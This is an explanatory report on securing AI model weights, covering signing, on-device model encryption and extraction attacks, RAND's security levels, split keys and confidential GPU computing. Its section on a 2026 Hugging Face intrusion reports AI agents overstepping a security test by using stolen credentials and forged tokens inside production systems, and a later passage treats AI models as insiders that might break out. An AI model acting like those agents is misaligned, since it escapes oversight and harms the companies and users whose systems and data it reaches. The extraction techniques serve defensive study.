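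Regaining control of the account doesn't invalidate the forged signatures. The log records that the thief's certificate was valid at the time of signing, so a forged model still passes verification for anyone who expects that account as the signer. The publisher has to tell users which log entries to reject, or sign under a new identity and persuade them to switch.

Keyless signing is probably safer for a small developer, who might otherwise leave a key file on a laptop. A large company with an HSM, two-person approval, timestamps and a log can protect a long-lived key well. If a company lets its automated build system sign models, it must also protect the code that controls the build, because someone who can edit that code may be able to get any file signed.

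### What the intruders reached at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems and remained there for about two and a half days. OpenAI described the intrusion as an unintended result of an internal cybersecurity test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and to credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's corrected description of the customer data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the agents could access from what they changed.

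| Asset | What the agents could do | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|---|
| Service, cloud and cluster credentials | Read them, including one stored secret that contained 136 keys | Revoked and replaced the affected credentials |
| An internal database | Read it | No writes and no bulk copying |
| Customer data | Read five datasets and records of search queries | No other customer datasets affected |
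| Some internal source code | Read and change it | No unauthorised changes |
| Software packages and container images (ready-to-run software bundles) | Possibly alter them through the source code | Files matched their expected hashes |
| Public models | Not established | No evidence of tampering |

One of the secrets was a key for signing identity tokens, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian consultancy noze. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) also reports that the agents used forged identity tokens. As at Microsoft, a stolen signing key let intruders create new credentials instead of stealing each one.

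Hugging Face had lost credentials before. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reported unauthorised access to secrets that members had stored for Spaces, the small applications they host on the site. BeyondMachines reported that the company then moved those secrets to a key management service and planned to replace its broad access tokens with narrower ones. Narrower tokens limit what a thief can do with a member's account, but they offer less protection when the stolen credentials belong to the hub's own systems.

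Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials quickly. On 20 July, OpenAI asked it to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that they no longer worked. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. These precautions were sensible because a company can revoke only the credentials it knows about, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

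Hugging Face's evidence is stronger for its own software than for the models it hosts. It could compare its packages and container images with known hashes, and in its first disclosure it called them "verified clean". For public models, it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. That finding still carries some weight because investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The AI research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated independently, and breached.company reports that their forensic findings agreed with Hugging Face's.

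### What a user could have checked

Without relying on Hugging Face's word, a user could have compared a model's current files with a copy downloaded before the intrusion, or with a hash saved before it. The security blog infosecge recommends that companies keep their own list of approved hashes. If the hashes matched, the intruders had not altered those files, but if they differed, the publisher might have released an update, so the user would have to ask the publisher.

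Many teams instead tell their software to download a particular commit, identified by a hash of its contents. This keeps out ordinary updates, but unless the software recalculates the hashes after the download, it still relies on the hub to send the right files. Someone downloading a model for the first time during the intrusion had no earlier copy to compare it with. They could look for an older copy on a mirror or ask another user for a hash, but neither would prove that the files came from the publisher.

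Publishers' signatures make this much easier. Someone downloading one of IBM's signed Granite models could have checked it that same day without an earlier copy, using the signing identity on IBM's website. But most models on Hugging Face had no publisher's signature to check.

Owners of private models couldn't use a hash or a signature to find out whether someone had read their weights, because copying a file doesn't change it. They had to rely on Hugging Face's logs, unless they had encrypted the files before uploading them and kept the key elsewhere.

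## Encrypted models inside phone apps

A developer can encrypt a private model and store it on a hub without sharing the key, but a customer's phone needs the key to run the model.

Developers have good reasons to put models in apps anyway. A model on the phone works without a network connection, is fast enough for live video, and keeps the user's photos and speech on the device. The developer also doesn't have to pay for servers to run it.

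The phone's owner may be an attacker, such as a competitor who has installed the app on a test phone or a fraudster studying how a loan app checks faces. The owner has the encrypted file from the start, and the phone must use the key each time the app loads the model. Phones normally stop their owners from reading a running app's memory, but someone who removes those restrictions ("rooting" or "jailbreaking" the phone) can often read it.

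### How many apps protected their models

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of those apps (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone could get them by unpacking the app. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% in one of the Chinese stores. The apps contained 6,522 models in total, of which 4,254 were unprotected. That is 65%, although the paper gives 77%.

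The team then tried to recover models from 82 of the protected apps. They could get the model to run in only 29, partly because some apps required a Chinese bank account or phone number. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). That rate isn't a reliable estimate for all apps, because the team favoured popular models and apps that were easy to operate. But they allowed only about two hours per app and used standard tools, so a determined attacker would probably have done better.

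Many app developers had bought their models from the same few suppliers, so the 18 successful attacks affected 347 apps. One encrypted model, which checks that the camera is pointing at a live person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps, so a thief could steal it by breaking only the least protected of them.

### Why encryption didn't stop them

Like a server, a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. Someone who controls the phone can wait for the app to do this, then copy the decrypted model from memory without breaking the encryption or learning the key.

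Sun and colleagues captured most of the models just as the apps were releasing the memory that held them. The apps had not erased the decrypted weights first. Erasing them promptly would have given the attacker less time.

More layers of encryption didn't help either. One loan app encrypted each model separately, packed the models into a single file and encrypted that file again. The app had to remove both layers to use the models, and the team found the decrypted models in memory. Of the 12 major companies the team contacted, five replied, and two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

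### What studies from 2025 and 2026 found

Unprotected models remain easy to find. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. It also reports that methods for stealing models from memory or through side channels often worked in the laboratory but failed on real apps. A tool called DeMistify reuses the parts of an app that run its model, so a thief doesn't have to work out how to run it. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

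Phone companies leave some of their own models readable too. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered a model from SafetyCore, the Android component that helps apps detect sensitive images, by analysing its stored files. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, November 2026) reported readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems. The weights came to about 370 MiB, or 177 MiB under a stricter test. The other files weren't necessarily encrypted, because the test looked mainly for weights stored as 32-bit numbers.

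Agyemang's team also changed 16 bytes of one Apple model on a jailbroken virtual iPhone, which altered its prediction for seven of eight test inputs. They did not see the system check the weights when the model ran. Owners who tamper with models on their own phones mostly harm themselves, but the tampering matters if a bank relies on a model on the phone to verify its customers.

Language models have shifted the greatest risk of model theft from app developers to platform companies such as Apple and Google. In 2026, Apple introduced one language model with 3 billion parameters and another with 20 billion for its devices, according to The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri*. The larger one doesn't fit in an iPhone's memory, so it runs from storage. On Android, a system service supplies language models to apps so that developers don't need to ship their own, according to Google's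 *Gemini Nano* documentation. When developers use this service, Google is the one with a language model to protect. An anonymous user has uploaded to Hugging Face what they describe as a copy of Gemini Nano taken from Google's browser, under the title *gemini nano extracted from chrome*.

### Apple's Core ML encryption

Core ML is Apple's framework for running models inside apps. Apple added encryption to it in 2020 and still documented the feature in 2026, though it announced a successor, Core AI, that June, according to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026). Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) explains the process:

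1. The developer requests a key in Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's cloud generates the key, stores it and sends a copy to the developer's computer.
2. Xcode compiles the model and encrypts the compiled version. The developer includes it in the app or delivers it separately through Apple's cloud.
3. When the app first loads the model, the phone's operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely. This is the only time the phone needs a network connection to get the key.
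4. Core ML decrypts the model in memory each time the app loads it. The file in storage stays encrypted.

The security consultant Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, found that the encryption is AES with a 128-bit key, which is too long to guess in practice. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key and the decryption on the phone. Its code is heavily obfuscated (deliberately hard to follow), and Pastuszak couldn't extract the key.

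But Pastuszak could still use the model. With a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a running program, he made an app run its encrypted model on inputs he chose. An attacker could do this many thousands of times and train an imitation on the outputs. The decrypted weights are also somewhere in the phone's memory, and an attacker with enough control might be able to copy them, although Pastuszak doesn't report doing so.

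The key may be easier to steal from the developer. Xcode saves it as a file next to the original model, and Apple suggests that the developer share it with colleagues through a secure store. Someone who steals that file doesn't have to get past FairPlay. On its *Core ML* page, Apple claims only that encryption enables "additional security".

### Where to keep the key

Core ML fetches its key from a server, but a developer has other options.

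| Method | What it makes harder | What someone with full control of the phone may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Key hidden in the app's code | Copying the model straight from the app file | Find the key once and decrypt the model in every copy of the app |
| Key fetched from a server | Decrypting a file without access to the server | Copy the key or the decrypted model once the phone has it |
| Key held in the phone's secure hardware | Copying the key to another device | Have the hardware decrypt the model, then copy it from memory |
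| Model runs wholly or partly in a TEE | Copying the weights inside the TEE | Use the model, and attack any part that runs outside |

Fritz AI's *Protecting Core ML Models*, an older guide for developers, shows the simplest method, in which the developer encrypts the model with a passphrase and the app decrypts it with the same passphrase. This is safer than shipping a readable file, but anyone who finds the passphrase in the app can publish it.

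A server can refuse to send the key to an unlicensed app or stop supplying it to new phones, but it can't take back a key that an attacker has copied. Secure hardware in a phone, like an HSM in a data centre, protects the key but not the plaintext it returns. Phone makers can also restrict which apps may use a model. With Samsung's *Knox ML Encryption Tool*, the developer lists the allowed apps and a hash of the certificate used to sign each one, which should keep out an impostor that merely copies an app's name.

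Only the TEE keeps weights out of ordinary memory while the model runs. Most phones have one called TrustZone, designed by the chip company Arm, but it usually has little memory and no easy access to the phone's AI processor. *TZ-LLM* (2025) overcame both limits on a development board, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. The first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than without the TEE, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. A TEE version without these improvements took about 4 to 11 times as long to produce the first token.

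Those delays are small enough for a real product, but an ordinary app developer can't easily use such a system. Phones still lack widely adopted software for running models in a TEE, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones. For now, the approach is more realistic for companies that control the phone's software.

### Disguising the weights outside the TEE

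Another approach keeps only the light calculations in the TEE and sends the heavy ones to the phone's graphics processor with disguised weights. The TEE gives the graphics processor W′, a disguised version of a table of weights W. For an input X, the graphics processor calculates XW′, and the TEE removes the disguise to get XW. Huang and colleagues report that one such scheme, ArrowCloak, took 46% longer to run than the same split without the disguise.

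Setting W′ = W + R, where R is a full table of random numbers, would hide W well, but the TEE would have to calculate XR and subtract it, which is as much work as calculating XW directly. Designers therefore use disguises that require less computation, such as shuffling the columns of W or multiplying each column by a secret number.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that several of these schemes share a weakness, which is that they don't change the direction of the secret columns. For example, if the TEE doubles a secret column from (3, 4) to (6, 8), it still points in the same direction. Many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so the public model will probably have a similar column, say (3.1, 3.9). The attacker can match the two by direction even after the TEE has shuffled the columns.

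Some schemes also add a simple pattern to the weights and change it every few rounds. This gives the attacker several versions of the same weights, each disguised differently. Zhou's team used four of these versions to calculate the pattern and remove it, then fine-tuned the recovered model on a small amount of data, typically less than 1% of the original training set. The attack produced close imitations of models protected by the earlier schemes, including ArrowCloak.

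The full attack needs a related public model, so it doesn't directly threaten a model trained from scratch. The team also designed a stronger disguise that defeated the attack on average, but they didn't adapt the attack to it. The history of these schemes suggests that somebody will do so soon.

### Whether it is worth encrypting a model the user must run

The argument against encryption is that the phone has to contain everything needed to run the model, so an attacker with enough control and patience can run it too, and probably copy it. A thief who copies the model from one phone can share it with everyone, so the developer has to protect it on every phone.

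Protection also inconveniences honest users. A Core ML app needs a network connection the first time it loads an encrypted model. Huang and colleagues report that MMGuard, a research tool that ties a model to its app, increased the model's start-up time by 50% to 69% and worked on only 37 of 43 apps.

Still, most people who would unpack a file won't spend weeks studying an app's memory. Sun's simple attack failed on 11 of the 29 apps in which the model ran, and Pastuszak never got Apple's key. Whether the extra work deters anyone depends on the model's value. Sun and colleagues found that a supplier of face-recognition software charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence. That would pay for a lot of a specialist's time, so encryption alone won't stop a serious competitor.

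Encryption may help the developer in court, though. US trade-secret law protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, which is hard to argue if the model is a readable file in a public app. US law also restricts bypassing technical protection on copyrighted works, although it isn't settled whether copyright covers model weights.

The developer still has to prove that a competitor's model is a copy. A watermark can help by making the model give unusual answers to secret test inputs. *THEMIS* (2025) adds watermarks to models already in apps. Huang and colleagues report that it worked on 327 of 403 Google Play apps, but could reduce accuracy by up to 12.76% when the developer lacked labelled data. They warn that a thief might disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format or filtering its answers.

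Encryption therefore makes most sense for specialised models that companies license to other businesses, such as document scanners and face filters. The likely thief is another company with a published app, which the owner can find and sue. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a licence, including one licence used by 12 companies. A lawsuit is much less useful against an anonymous person who uploads the weights.

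Encrypting an unmodified open-weight model is pointless because anyone can download it, but a developer's private fine-tuned version may be worth protecting. If a single leak would cause serious and permanent harm, the model should run in a data centre instead of on customers' phones, so that its owner can release the key only to attested hardware.

Models that guard against fraud are harder to protect with encryption. Sun and colleagues found models that check for a live person in 872 apps, 59% of the apps with models. Encryption makes such a model's weights harder to study, but a fraudster can still test fake faces on his own phone until one passes. A bank that uses such a model should assume that attackers can run it as often as they like, and should make the final decision on its own server.

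## Frontier model weights and RAND's security levels

A developer can control which people and programs use a model's decryption key in a data centre, but not on a customer's phone. However, a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is worth far more to a thief than a face filter, so its owner may have to defend it against a foreign intelligence service as well as a rival company.

A thief also gets the model without the safeguards around it. Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. The difference is that filters block more kinds of request to Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document.

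### Five levels and five kinds of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights and used interviews with 32 experts to work out which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Encryption and keys | Protection around the weights |
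|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks | An ordinary cloud data centre and a log of access |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Keys and weights on machines that less secure programs don't share | Interfaces that don't let staff read the weights directly |
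| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | A key created in a TEE and stored only there | A TEE that resists physical attack, and a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No way to recover a lost key | An isolated network, or an HSM-like device that holds the whole model |

Key length hardly matters after level 1, because nobody can guess even a 128-bit key. The higher levels mostly restrict who can reach the decrypted weights and how much data can leave the machines that hold them.

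At level 4, the TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs the model's answers and nothing else. TEEs on GPUs were not ready for production in mid-2024, but RAND included this measure because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

An ordinary HSM can protect a key but can't run a large model. For level 5, RAND proposed a new kind of device that would store the weights, run and fine-tune the model, and have no function for exporting the weights. RAND knew of no existing example. It also mistakenly specified an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a standard with only four levels.

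The rule against key recovery removes a route an attacker could exploit, such as persuading a help desk to restore access. It also means that a developer who loses the key can no longer decrypt anything encrypted with it.

### Turning level 3 into a checklist

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks level 3 down into 262 controls. They address 31 of the attack routes that criminals and insiders could most feasibly use, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which includes encrypting stored data, protecting data in transit, managing keys and requiring two people to approve an action. Cloud companies that sell to the US government already follow parts of the catalogue.

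Level 3 of the 2024 benchmark requires far more than encrypting a file. Even authorised staff can't open the weights directly. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out, and up to 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network. Only 20 may make full copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

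Some of the experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces make the choice easier, because researchers who can test a model without reading its weights pose less risk.

### One model from training to use

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters and stores each in 2 bytes, so the weights take up 1 TB. The developer encrypts them with envelope encryption and keeps the wrapping keys in an HSM behind a key management service.

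| Stage | Where the data key is | Who or what can use it | Where the weights are in plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | In the training machines' memory while they save or load | The training job's account | GPU memory, main memory and possibly temporary files |
| Storage | Wrapped, beside the encrypted weights | Accounts on the key service's list | Nowhere |
| Transfer | Wrapped again for the destination | The transfer program, once people have approved the copy | Nowhere |
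| Inference | In each server's memory while it loads the model | The inference cluster's account | Main memory during loading, then GPU memory |

A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can resume after a failure. It has to resume without waiting for a person, so its account needs permission to decrypt checkpoints as well as encrypt them. Training programs may write a checkpoint to a local disk before uploading it, and that copy needs encryption too. A crash dump could also contain weights or keys, and Microsoft suspected that its stolen signing key had been in one.

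An administrator can copy or delete the encrypted files in storage but can't read them. The people who manage the key service could be a greater danger, because anyone who can edit the list of authorised accounts can add their own. The developer should therefore make sure nobody controls both the list and the files.

To send the model to another data centre, the developer can leave the 1 TB file encrypted and have the key service wrap the file's data key for the destination. If the developer relies on server-side encryption instead, the weights are in plaintext at both ends of the connection.

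At the destination, each inference server (a machine that runs the finished model for users) obtains the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them into its GPUs. It can then erase the data key and the copy in main memory, which leaves only the working copy in the GPUs.

### Shared approval and split keys

A key service can require two or more people to approve a sensitive request, such as exporting a key or adding an account to its list. A thief then has to deceive more than one person or take over more than one person's computer. At level 4, RAND also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that handles weights. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

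Approval rules depend on the software that enforces them, so an administrator who can switch off a rule doesn't need a second person's approval. Splitting the key avoids this problem because no single person has enough information to reconstruct it.

Adi Shamir's secret sharing, published in 1979, divides a key among several people so that a chosen number of them can recover it. To let any two of three people recover a secret number, a computer makes it the value at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, then gives each person a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. Cutting a 256-bit key into two halves would be less secure, because someone with one half would need to guess only the other 128 bits, and less reliable, because losing either half would make the key useless.

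The calculation uses remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 11, a secret of 7 and a random slope of 3, the line is:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. The first two people find the slope by subtracting 10 from 2 to get −8, which equals 3 (mod 11). They then subtract the slope from f(1) to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Someone with only the first share can't rule out any number from 0 to 10 as the secret. Real systems use an enormous prime, and a curve instead of a line if more than two people must take part.

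The key is most vulnerable when people combine their shares, because the complete key is then in one place. They should do this inside an HSM, so that none of them can keep a copy.

The key service's log helps the developer detect misuse. From level 2 onwards, RAND asks for logs that nobody can edit, and at level 4 it also asks for hardware that enforces this, such as a one-way link to a separate network. Otherwise an intruder with administrator access could use the key and delete the evidence.

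### The account that needs no approval

When a server fails, its replacement has to load the model at once, whatever the hour, so people can't approve every restart the way they can approve a new copy of the model. The developer therefore gives the inference cluster a service account, an identity for programs, and lets that account decrypt the weights automatically.

This account becomes the obvious target. An intruder who can run code under it can request the data key just as a new server would, without breaking AES, opening the HSM or deceiving anyone who holds a share of a key. An employee who can change the software on the cluster may be able to do the same.

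The developer can restrict the account to certain machines and networks, and compare the key service's log with its own records of server starts. If 1,000 servers started and the log shows 1,001 requests for the key, the developer should investigate the discrepancy. But an intruder on a server that is already running may be able to copy the weights from memory, and the key service would log nothing unusual.

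At that point, the best remaining defence is to limit how much data can leave. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry out 1 TB in about 13 minutes. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests an interface limited to 400 KB an hour. A thief might need only a 4-bit copy of the example model, which is 250 GB, but extracting it through that interface would take 71 years.

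RAND's other example for level 3 is less convincing. It would allow each researcher 1 GB of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take the 4-bit copy in five months. Over a year, the full quotas would add up to 60% of the original 1 TB, although RAND elsewhere suggests a total of less than 1%.

At level 4 the limit covers every connection, including the one that carries answers to customers. RAND gives 5% of the weights' size per year as an example, but says more research is needed to set the figure properly. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB a second. At roughly 4 bytes per token, everyone using that installation would share about 400 tokens a second, far too few for a popular chatbot. This helps explain why the experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they were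 both ineffective and ruinous for ordinary use.

### What official guidance requires

The 2024 US guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which is not legally binding, recommends protecting keys with a hardware security module (HSM), using the latest version of TLS for data in transit, and using phishing-resistant logins. Its passage on HSMs does not specify who may request decryption, a gap that matters most once an intruder has broken in.

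The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about plaintext. For the most capable models, it calls for at least 256-bit encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit, with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip built into a computer. It also calls for developers to decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

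Like an HSM, a TPM stops a thief from copying a key but not from using it through an authorised program. The requirement to keep plaintext off disks is useful because it rules out forgotten temporary files, which are one of the easier ways for a model to leak.

### Where the developers stand

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it announced that access to its weights required authorisation from two people. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that Anthropic began in April 2026. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy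 work.

These measures deal directly with the service-account problem, but Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of accounts that still have access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

OpenAI has taken some similar steps. According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet and other networks. To protect its weights, it blocked internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them. Some rooms required a fingerprint scan.

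Google DeepMind ties its security goals to RAND's levels. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended level 2 for several dangerous capabilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for future models, so they don't show what level the company had reached.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

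Anthropic's own statements make the rating plausible. According to The Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, according to Protothema, a Greek news site. The Israeli news site ynet notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

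Progress seems to have been slow. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards level 5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. If both estimates are right, OpenAI and Anthropic gained at most about one level in a year and a half, while their models became far more capable.

### Insiders, ideas and answers

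Encryption doesn't stop an insider who is allowed to decrypt. RAND warns that a foreign agent can recruit an employee by posing as someone else and inventing a cause that the employee supports, so the agency doesn't need to find a traitor. Restricting interfaces and requiring more than one person's approval reduce what one person can take. Colleagues can also help by spotting warning signs. In almost 40% of the employee theft cases that ended in conviction in a US Defense Department study cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

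Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider, and Anthropic now plans for the possibility that its own models will break out of its systems. An AI agent with a service account's permissions can request any key that the account can.

Ideas are harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can remember an idea and repeat it in conversation, whereas a 1 TB file is hard to smuggle out. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that improve models. They found 44 ways such knowledge could leak and defined five more security levels to protect it.

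These ideas are valuable because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The team's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means telling each employee only what the job requires. Babel reports that OpenAI was already doing this in 2024 when it developed its o1 model, requiring staff to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

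The two frameworks also overlap, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A developer that wants to protect its ideas therefore has to protect its weights as well, but it could reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas.

Customers can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. OpenAI told VentureBeat, for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an online interface to keep control of the weights. But the interface has to return readable answers, and someone can collect a large number of them and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The new model may be good enough to compete with the original, though it isn't an exact copy.

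Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can send requests and looking for suspicious patterns across accounts. It considers these defences less reliable than its other measures. A patient copier can spread requests over thousands of accounts, and strict limits also affect honest customers who use the model heavily.

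### The case for level 5

The strongest reason to start on level 5 now is how long it takes to build. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years, while models improve within months. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Its co-author Edouard Harris warned that the industry could end up with dozens of data centres that nobody can upgrade to the necessary security.

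If Chinese developers catch up, stolen American weights would be worth less to them, but Thiergart argues that the risk of sabotage would then grow. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a country that loses even a few weeks to damaged equipment or corrupted training data might never catch up. This argument is speculative, but it gives a reason to secure the data centre even if a rival already has an equally good model.

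The main objection to level 5 is that it would slow research, perhaps enough for a developer to lose its lead. Thiergart accepts much of this. She considers US security clearances too slow for the industry and expects the strict separation of information in secret government programmes to reduce productivity too much. Many of the developers' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote site. She also leaves open whether a developer could serve a level 5 model to users at all.

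Smaller security improvements also take time away from research. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of development computers, according to ynet.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether the expense would be worthwhile. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

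A developer can take on the burdens of level 5 security in stages. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and begins with 43 controls for facilities, hardware and staff, which need years of planning. Designing a new data centre so that it can be isolated later has little effect on researchers today, whereas disconnecting them from the internet would slow them down immediately. The developer can postpone the disconnection but has to settle the design before construction begins.

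## Releasing weight keys only to verified hardware: the Weight Custody Manifest

A developer that builds its own data centre can control who enters the building and what leaves the network. But some customers want the model to run in their own data centres. A bank may not be allowed to send its records to an outside company, and a government may require its data to stay in the country.

The developer then has to send its weights to a site it doesn't control. An administrator there could copy them even if a contract forbids it, and the developer might never find out. NVIDIA says the biggest risk for model providers is that the owner of the infrastructure will steal the weights.

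A developer that sells access to its model over the internet keeps its weights, but customers have to send their data out. If it hands over readable weights instead, customers can keep their data in-house, but they can also keep the model. NVIDIA proposes a way to protect both the weights and the data in a 2026 reference design. The developer delivers the model encrypted, and a key service releases the data key only after the customer's hardware has shown what software it is running. Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's technology to protect model weights on customers' premises, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

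### What the hardware isolates

Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor shares the hardware among them, and on an ordinary server it can read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor prevents this with a feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. For confidential computing, the H100 needs a processor with one of these features or Arm's equivalent (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*).

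A server's main memory is in modules outside the processor. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's data on its way to those modules and decrypts it on the way back, so the data is in plaintext only inside the processor. The hypervisor can still switch off the virtual machine and see how much data goes in and out.

Protecting the CPU isn't enough for a language model, because most of the calculation happens on the GPU. In July 2023, NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU with its own TEE. When an operator turns on its confidential mode, the host computer can no longer read the GPU's memory. The H100 blocks the host with access rules but doesn't encrypt that memory, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The weights are therefore stored there in plaintext. Physically tapping them would still be harder than tapping main memory, because the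 GPU's memory chips are sealed in the same package as its processor.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the two exchange data through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that other software on the server can read. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer. The GPU copies it, decrypts it internally and does the calculation, then encrypts the result and returns it the same way. Some control messages are sent unencrypted, and the timing of transfers may also leak information.

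| Where the weights may be | Protection on an H100 server | Encrypted there? |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the confidential virtual machine | The processor blocks other software | Yes |
| Bounce buffer | None, so the data must already be encrypted | Yes |
| GPU memory | The GPU blocks the host computer | No |
| Links between GPUs | None | No |

The unencrypted links matter for large models because the GPUs running them constantly exchange partial results. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least 13 of them. Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100's, encrypts this traffic. Rubin, the newest generation, also has a confidential mode, and NVIDIA now offers protection for a whole rack of GPUs.

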